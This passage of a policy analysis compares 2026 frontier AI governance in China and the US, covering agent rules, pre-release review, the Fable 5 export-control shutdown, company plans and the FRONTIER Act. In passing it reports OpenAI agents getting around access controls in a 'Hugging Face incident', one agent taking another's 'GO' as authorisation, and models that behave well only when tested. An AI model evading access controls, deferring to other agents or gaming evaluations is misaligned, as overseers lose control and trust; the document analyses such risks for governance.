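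The material on deception and shutdown could still shape later requirements. The 31-risk standard grew out of a technical document that the same committee published in February 2024, and the standard took effect 21 months later. If the newer material also became a standard in that time, it could be part of the filing tests by mid-2028. There is no public commitment to add it. China also has no general AI law, though Merits & Tree reports that the state planning agency called in July for faster work on one.

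### Rules for agents

On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a translation. The guidelines separate decisions that only the user may make from those the agent may make with the user's authorisation and those it may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to use filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment and self-regulation by platforms. The guidelines mostly list tasks for regulators, so most of the actual duties have yet to be written.

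Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". In their view, people can always restrain an agent with computing quotas, spending limits, access controls and a shutdown mechanism. The Hugging Face incident two months later weakened this argument, because OpenAI's agents got around their access controls. Still, OpenAI could have shut them down earlier if it had understood what they were doing.

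Seven national standards for connecting agents, which are also guidance, followed in the summer. They cover identity codes and how agents describe their abilities, find one another and use tools, according to a Chinese industry newsletter from July.

The firmest rule so far is an industry ministry notice of November 6 on phones, tablets and wearables with pre-installed agents. These devices need a permit to connect to China's telecom networks, and before granting one, the ministry will now require a fraud risk assessment and tests of how the agent works with the device. According to ITHome, agents may not operate another company's app unless its developer has agreed. A manufacturer that upgrades an agent over the air must submit a plan and then a report, and can formally offer the upgrade to users only after an expert assessment. This covers changes to the agent that a one-off approval would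 miss. But the notice applies to consumer devices, so it would not cover agents running in a company's data centre.

Two days earlier, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba had signed a voluntary pact on AI agents. They promised risk assessments, monitoring and automatic cut-offs for abnormal behaviour, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

An August 2025 draft on ethics reviews is probably the Chinese proposal that comes closest to addressing concerns about AGI. According to Mondaq, research on highly autonomous decision-making systems would need a second review by experts after passing an initial one. Unlike the filing system, this requirement would apply during development. But the draft's priorities include bias, robustness and record-keeping, and an ethics panel may not be equipped to judge whether a model could escape its test environment.

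### Could the same system handle AGI?

Brian Tse, who runs the Chinese AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, said that dumplings are subject to more safety rules than AI is. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), he recommends China's registration and safety assessment before release as a model for binding rules in other countries.

The numbers support him up to a point. Officials have processed more than a thousand services, and the country's AI industry has kept growing. ABC Color reports that over 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that mandatory review before release is unworkable or would kill the industry. It also shows that a government can get access to products before launch, and that even Apple will wait for the review.

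The filing requirement is much weaker evidence that reviewers could judge an AGI. Checking answers against a list of forbidden content takes fairly little work, but the METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI showed that investigating what agents did and why takes much more. The CAC was already struggling with the number of filings in 2024, according to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, and was considering full reviews for high-risk models only. In September and October 2026, it added new services at more than three times the average monthly rate of 2024. It may have hired more reviewers, or each review may have become quicker and shallower. An AGI licence would involve far fewer applicants, so the difficulty would be the depth of each review.

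Adjusting a model until it passes is also a problem. This works reasonably well for content, because a model that has stopped producing forbidden answers has mostly been fixed. But a model that can detect when officials are testing it might learn to behave well only during tests, and each adjustment after a failed test would reinforce that behavior.

The filing requirement's most serious limit is that it applies only when a developer is about to release a service to the public. It could be a useful last check on an AGI, but a government worried about loss of control would also need a check before the developer first ran the model with access to tools.

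## US government review before release, and three company plans to formalise it

US federal law does not require developers to show a model to the government before releasing it. Even so, in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two leading models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan that summer for a more regular system. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models, but they disagree about who, if anyone, should be able to stop a release.

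### Voluntary testing and the June executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests frontier models with their developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many other leading companies have since agreed to this, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The early agreements promised access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI also evaluates Chinese models that anyone can download. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

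On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design another voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

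The threshold depends only on hacking ability. An AGI would almost certainly cross it, since hacking is something skilled people can do. But the order does not tell reviewers to check whether a model resists human control or could help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service sees other possible gaps, since major developers may decline to take part and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

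The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It argues that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" but creates what such an agency would need, a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous. The argument holds for hacking, but a mandatory system would need similar benchmarks for the other dangers.

Officials finished the framework in early August and kept it private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about it on August 4, and smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could tune its model to score just below the threshold. There is much less reason to hide which kinds of model the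 framework covers or what happens after a bad result. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so developers know whether to expect a review.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger tool, export controls. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier, and got it to do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly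 had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said other released models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort", used only after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate.

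On June 26, a second letter allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after nineteen days, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, the official record of US regulations.

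OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, at the government's request, it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. OpenAI had said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*.

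The legal basis for the Anthropic letter is doubtful. Lutnick relied on a law about technologies essential to national security and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter, although the return of Fable 5 may leave the court little to decide.

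### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He had made the argument at length in August for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He wrote that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one, because the government sets the standard and decides who gets early access and when the public gets access. The action against Anthropic also showed other developers what might happen if they turned down a "voluntary" request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion from the political right by June 26.

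Anthropic's case comes close to licensing, since the letter required a licence, but only for access by foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a company that checked passports could probably have kept its American customers. The letter went further than most licensing proposals by covering foreign employees who used the models inside Anthropic. The EU and Chinese rules cover internal use much less directly.

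OpenAI's case is less clear. Nobody ordered it to limit GPT-5.6, and there is no way to know what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. But whatever the order says, OpenAI needed permission in practice. The government made its request two weeks after Anthropic had lost two products overnight, and OpenAI launched widely only after the government agreed.

So Conner's label fits what happened in June and July, but whether it describes a lasting system is less certain. His main evidence is two cases within a month, both from before officials had finished the framework. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether later reviews end in advice or approval. The arrangement lacks the protections that licence applicants normally get, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. The executive order explicitly creates no rights that companies could enforce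 in court.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
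2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord addresses what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident more directly than the June order does. An internal team responsible for checking the monitoring might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on those tests. The accord also applies during training, long before the June order's 30-day review.

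The accord's weakness is enforcement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies "have to self-police". The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Writing about the June order, Just Security had pointed out that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest. Here, they might want to influence what a later law requires.

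The companies had no public deadlines until December 3, when they met officials in charge of the accord. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor hired on time could spend its first month without agreed minimum standards to audit against. Each company's board committee should also meet by the end of January to review compliance.

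### Three plans for a permanent system

OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. The plan would strengthen CAISI and eventually require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

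Anthropic followed with its *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10, two days before the government made the company withdraw its models. The policy proposes letting the government "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The four risks it covers are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse.

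Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed in July a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under government supervision. Industry would pay for most of it, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of compute. The leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

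| | OpenAI | Hassabis | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The "most capable" models, with no figure given | Scores on benchmarks that the standards body sets and updates | More than 10^25 operations in training, and a developer with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Tester | CAISI | The standards body, with federal agencies and the national laboratories | The developer, with at least one qualified independent evaluator reviewing its work |
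| Timetable | Mandatory once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, with a legal deadline for each evaluation | Voluntary at first, with up to 30 days for each review, and mandatory once the tests have proved themselves | Could start with a lighter approach and become stricter as models and evaluators improve |
| Power to refuse | None, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses the deadline | None at first, but later a model must pass before release in the US | Government can block or deter dangerous releases, with fines linked to worldwide revenue |

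The triggers would cover different companies. A start-up that trained a model as good as the leading ones at low cost would meet Hassabis's benchmarks but could easily fall below Anthropic's thresholds for compute and money. Anthropic's rules would instead cover a rich company that had wasted a huge amount of compute on a mediocre model. The advantage of Anthropic's approach is that a company would know before training whether the rules applied to it.

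Hassabis expects companies to want the "frontier" label, and told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". That may well be true while the review is voluntary. Once failing the review could keep a product off the US market, a developer would have a reason to keep its benchmark scores just below the "frontier" threshold.

OpenAI's deadline makes its plan similar to US merger review, in which companies can generally complete a deal if the waiting period ends without objection. But antitrust officials can ask a court to stop a merger, and CAISI would have no such power over a model. The plan relies on publicity and liability instead. A public finding that a model was dangerous would embarrass its developer, and customers and insurers might react. It is doubtful that this would be enough to stop a launch when a competitor was about to release something similar.

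The phrase "block or deter" in Anthropic's plan covers two different powers. An official who can block a release can prevent the harm, while a large fine only gives the company a reason to be careful. Even a fine linked to worldwide revenue might not deter a company that expected to win the whole market or wrongly thought its model was safe.

None of the plans would have required permission for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, because they all concentrate on release. OpenAI's comes closest to covering such tests, because assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine powerful models in internal use and the systems for monitoring them. But its duty to report incidents applies to "deployed models", which would exclude the internal model that led the attack. Anthropic's plan would require developers to secure their whole development environment against internal and external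 threats. Hassabis mostly encourages good internal practice, although the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

### Would OpenAI's steps come in the wrong order?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that the duties in OpenAI's plan form a sequence rather than a list, and that the later steps depend on things that do not exist yet. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and there is no body of certified assessors. Creating both would take years.

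OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. The institute mainly worries that Congress would override state laws, such as California's, before the federal system was working, because overriding them could take much less time than setting up that system.

OpenAI's text partly addresses this. It says the federal framework should be in place before it replaces state law, and CAISI should take on new duties gradually, as it gets the money and staff to perform them. It would also copy the main state requirements into federal law, so developers would still have to publish safety plans and report incidents. But a framework can be "in place" long before anyone can carry it out. Congress could deal with this by keeping the state laws until CAISI had completed, say, its first ten evaluations on time. Anthropic sets a simpler condition, that federal law should not override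 state law unless it is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

The institute's point about deadlines is harder to answer. Since a developer could release its model whenever CAISI ran out of time, the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough money to finish its reviews. Congress could weaken the law by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing it. CAISI could also miss deadlines if several companies submitted models in the same month. When the Food and Drug Administration misses a target date, by contrast, the drug stays off the market. That protects the public when the agency is overworked but makes every delay the company's problem, which is presumably why OpenAI prefers its own version.

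The institute also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be quicker to set up and more independent.

### Does the standards body exist?

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted his standards body to be working before the end of the year. A similar body is in development but does not seem to have opened. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

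The companies plan to run SAFA without government oversight, a key difference from Hassabis's proposal, though this was not their first choice. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator but dropped the effort after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

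Without the government, SAFA would not be much like FINRA. FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires nearly all of them to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its work. SAFA could only hold companies to what they had agreed to. Its planned work is still useful, and includes supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for incident reports and certifying auditors. Certification could help with the September accord, which requires auditors but does not create a way to certify them. The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to join the first round of evaluations.

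### The argument over licensing

The best-known case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in 2023 by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, including some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a released model is difficult to prevent, and models can spread quickly once they are available. They proposed setting safety standards, requiring registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcing the standards, possibly by requiring licences to release or even develop a model.

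Their point about models spreading is the strongest argument for a check before release, but it applies mainly to open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded copies to run themselves. Fable 5 ran on servers under Anthropic's control, and the company took it offline within hours. A quick and lawful power to suspend such a model might achieve much of what a licence would, unless the model caused damage very quickly or had already escaped.

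Critics most often object that licensing would protect the companies that already lead the market. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it, and of driving state regulation that hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies. Anthropic's new plan also exempts them, and Hassabis would exempt any model not at the frontier.

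This is a good answer for start-ups, but it does not help developers of open-weight models that are good enough to qualify. Those developers may find it much harder to pass, because they cannot add safeguards after release or monitor how people use their models, and users can remove the original safeguards. The leading companies also have most reason to fear these competitors. A Mozilla report in September put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the best closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the site that many in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable.

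The argument for licensing can be right even if its supporters have a conflict of interest, and Meta and Nvidia have commercial interests of their own in opposing regulation. But the conflict matters a lot when deciding who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with frontier developers and others. Hassabis wants the standards body to consult those developers at first and create its own secret tests later, which would reduce their influence.

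Reviews before release could also take too long. If the leading closed models are only about four months ahead, a 30-day review uses up roughly a quarter of that lead. The delay to GPT-5.6 was only thirteen days, though, and reviewers could do much of their work while a company was finishing its own tests. Congress could also exempt a licensing agency from some of the usual rulemaking procedures so that it could keep up with the technology. But those procedures give companies notice of new rules and a chance to challenge them, which Anthropic did not get in June.

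Delays would also affect US developers more than their Chinese competitors. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, wherever it was made, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how a US body would make Chinese companies submit theirs. A ban on selling untested models in the US would have some effect on companies that wanted American customers, but would do little about models that people could already download. The threat of a sudden shutdown may even push foreign customers towards those downloadable models. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that if the US could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies too, according to The National Law Review.

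The tests may also be too weak to support a refusal. Hassabis allows for this by keeping the review voluntary until the tests have proved "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that. A government could start with hacking, where a test can at least check whether an attack worked, and wait for better tests of loss of control.

The danger of political misuse has become harder to dismiss since June. The administration that switched off Anthropic's models was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Conner imagines a government secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to find out under the current arrangement.

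Because of this kind of danger, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The James Madison Institute thinks existing voluntary testing is enough. Both options limit what a president can do, but neither would stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider giving the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. This is the better approach because an official with a sound reason to stop a release should be able to explain it to a judge, in private if the details are classified, and the company would know what it had to fix.

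## The FRONTIER Act: published safety plans, licensed auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would write into federal law much of what three states already require of AI developers. It would also add licensed assessors and a power to suspend work on a model, neither of which those states have. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the US House on July 23, 2026.

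### The state laws underneath it

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same trigger as California's SB 53: more than 10^26 training operations. Most duties apply only to developers that earn over $500 million a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template in which large developers must publish and follow a safety framework (a documented plan for managing catastrophic risks), publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

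New York also has its register of large developers. Illinois became the first state to require a yearly outside audit when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

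Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws together essentially a national framework. Replacing them with a weak federal law could therefore leave the public worse off.

That worry nearly defeated the sponsors' first attempt. On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The sponsors then split up the draft. The House Science Committee cleared eleven bills in July that contained most of it, while the rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

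### Who is covered

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report on each new or substantially modified model, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
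| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The middle tier would cover some companies that the states mostly do not regulate. For example, a laboratory that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years would need a safety framework under the bill, even though its revenue would be far below the states' threshold.

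Nearly everything then depends on "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
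- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill does not count a fall in share values as property damage, so a trading agent that set off a stock market crash would probably not qualify.

### Plans, registration and incidents

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements. These minimums would partly address Arnold and Llerena's warning that companies have a reason to assess less when the law sets no minimum.

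Registration under the bill is weaker than a licence. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee, but the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing one. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which would be small for a company that had spent a billion dollars on AI.

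The incident rules are a bigger improvement on state law. State laws require actual harm before a developer must report stolen model weights or loss of control. The bill drops that requirement, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack if one of the models exceeded 10^26 operations. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue over what it covers. A developer must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Counting from OpenAI's alarm on July 19, the deadline would have been July 22, a day after the company disclosed the attack publicly. The report could have been much more detailed than California's short form, because the Under Secretary could require extra information by regulation.

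The FRONTIER Act covers internal use more than most of the laws and plans so far. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so a research model like the one that led the Hugging Face attack might never appear in one.

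### How an assessor gets and loses its licence

Each year, an auditor checks whether a company ran the tests its framework promised. An IVO separately judges whether those tests and the company's safeguards are good enough.

An organisation applies for a licence by submitting a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan covers its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will check that developers fix problems and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" of competing private regulators.

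A very large developer would choose and hire its own IVO, and would have to give the IVO access to its records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, so the developer could not soften the report first. The developer would then have fourteen days to describe its response, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether that response is adequate.

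The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan, if it loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fail the legal standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. That exception gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed IVO is immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

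The standard is permissive. It accepts safeguards if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion if an assessor values each life at $10 million. A model with $5 billion in expected benefits would pass, even if another month of safety work could have removed most of the danger. It could also pass if the benefits went mainly to the developer and its customers while other people bore the risk. A better test would also require developers to take any further precaution whose cost was small compared with the risk it removed.

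### Licensing the assessor instead of the model

The bill would not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. A company could launch one even if its IVO had just called the safeguards inadequate. It would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to respond to its report, but the bill has no specific penalty for rejecting a recommended fix. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the company broke its own published framework. Otherwise, the main consequence would be embarrassment, since the company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

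This design has three advantages. A slow assessor would not hold up a product, so developers would have less reason to fight the system. An assessor already inside the company can also examine internal use, which a release licence would not cover. Finally, current tests may be too crude for a yes-or-no decision about a model, but an expert can often tell when a company's monitoring is poor.

The weak point is that the developer picks the assessor, and might well want a lenient one. King expects competition to reward quality, because no developer wants an IVO known for being slow or incompetent, but a lenient IVO can be quick and competent. Fathom, which advocates IVOs, points out that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in the field, but with catastrophic risks that failure could itself be a catastrophe. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment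 at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is a better safeguard if the power is used.

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his colleagues were also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure.

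The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers then have a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an assessor. If the rules took the full 180 days, developers would have about eighteen months from enactment, even if the first licence were issued as soon as the rules were finished.

### The power to suspend a model

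The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The order could last up to 45 days, and in that time the developer could get a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Orders would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely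 on its outputs. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

The "imminent" standard may be easier to meet than the word suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act because a material risk existed now, without showing that a disaster was close. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but except on constitutional claims, it could not review a provisional order until a final one followed.

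Anthropic's case in June shows why this matters. Its Fable 5 model was unavailable for nineteen days, well within the length of one provisional order. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received reasons, conditions for restoring the model and a hearing if it applied for one, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. These are large improvements on a letter sent under export controls. But an ordinary challenge still could not have reached a judge in time, and the Secretary would not have had to publish the provisional order. A closed court hearing within a week or two would fix the first problem with little loss of safety.

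The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that disliked those limits could try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as keeping hacking tools from foreigners.

Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act overlaps with this power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Requiring that ability would be a useful addition, since an emergency order achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out. But if both bills passed as they stand, the FRONTIER Act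 could block some Homeland Security orders, because it overrides other powers to act on imminent catastrophic risk unless a law expressly refers to it.

### How far it reaches over agents

The FRONTIER Act has no separate rules for agents, but its clause on cyberattacks and crimes committed without meaningful human oversight clearly applies to them. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent took another agent's "GO" as authorisation. Such approval would not count as oversight under the bill, because the oversight must be human. A harder case is a person who approves hundreds of agent actions an hour without reading them. The bill leaves regulators and courts to decide whether that oversight is "meaningful".

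The damage threshold is harder to meet. The attack came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, so it would count as a catastrophic risk only if harm on that scale had been foreseeable. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a group of agents stole $2 million from each of 600 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 600 separate thefts.

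Another clause excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". Other companies' agents are software too. If agents built on three developers' models together shut down a power grid, all three developers could be covered, because a material contribution need not be the main one. But a developer whose agent had only passed on a maintenance schedule would have a decent argument that it was not covered. The exclusion is fairly narrow, and probably sensible for ordinary software in which a model plays a minor part.

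The bill doesn't require anyone to assess different developers' models as a group. Each framework covers one developer's models, and each IVO assesses one developer at a time, so the bill shares the gap that Nugteren found in the EU's AI Act. An IVO with several clients might notice a dangerous interaction between two clients' models, but confidentiality terms could stop it from sharing what it learned from one client with the other. Companies that only deploy agents have no duties under the bill, though states could still regulate them.

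### Objections and replies

The bill establishes the office that would run this system only in a line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill provides no budget or special hiring powers. The office could charge fees only for registration. Yet within 180 days it would have to write three sets of regulations and open two reporting channels. The June draft would instead have given CAISI a role in licensing IVOs, along with $100 million a year. King replies that CAISI can supply the methods without being the regulator, and urges Congress to fund it heavily. That funding would help with testing but would not pay for the staff who decide which assessors should get a licence.

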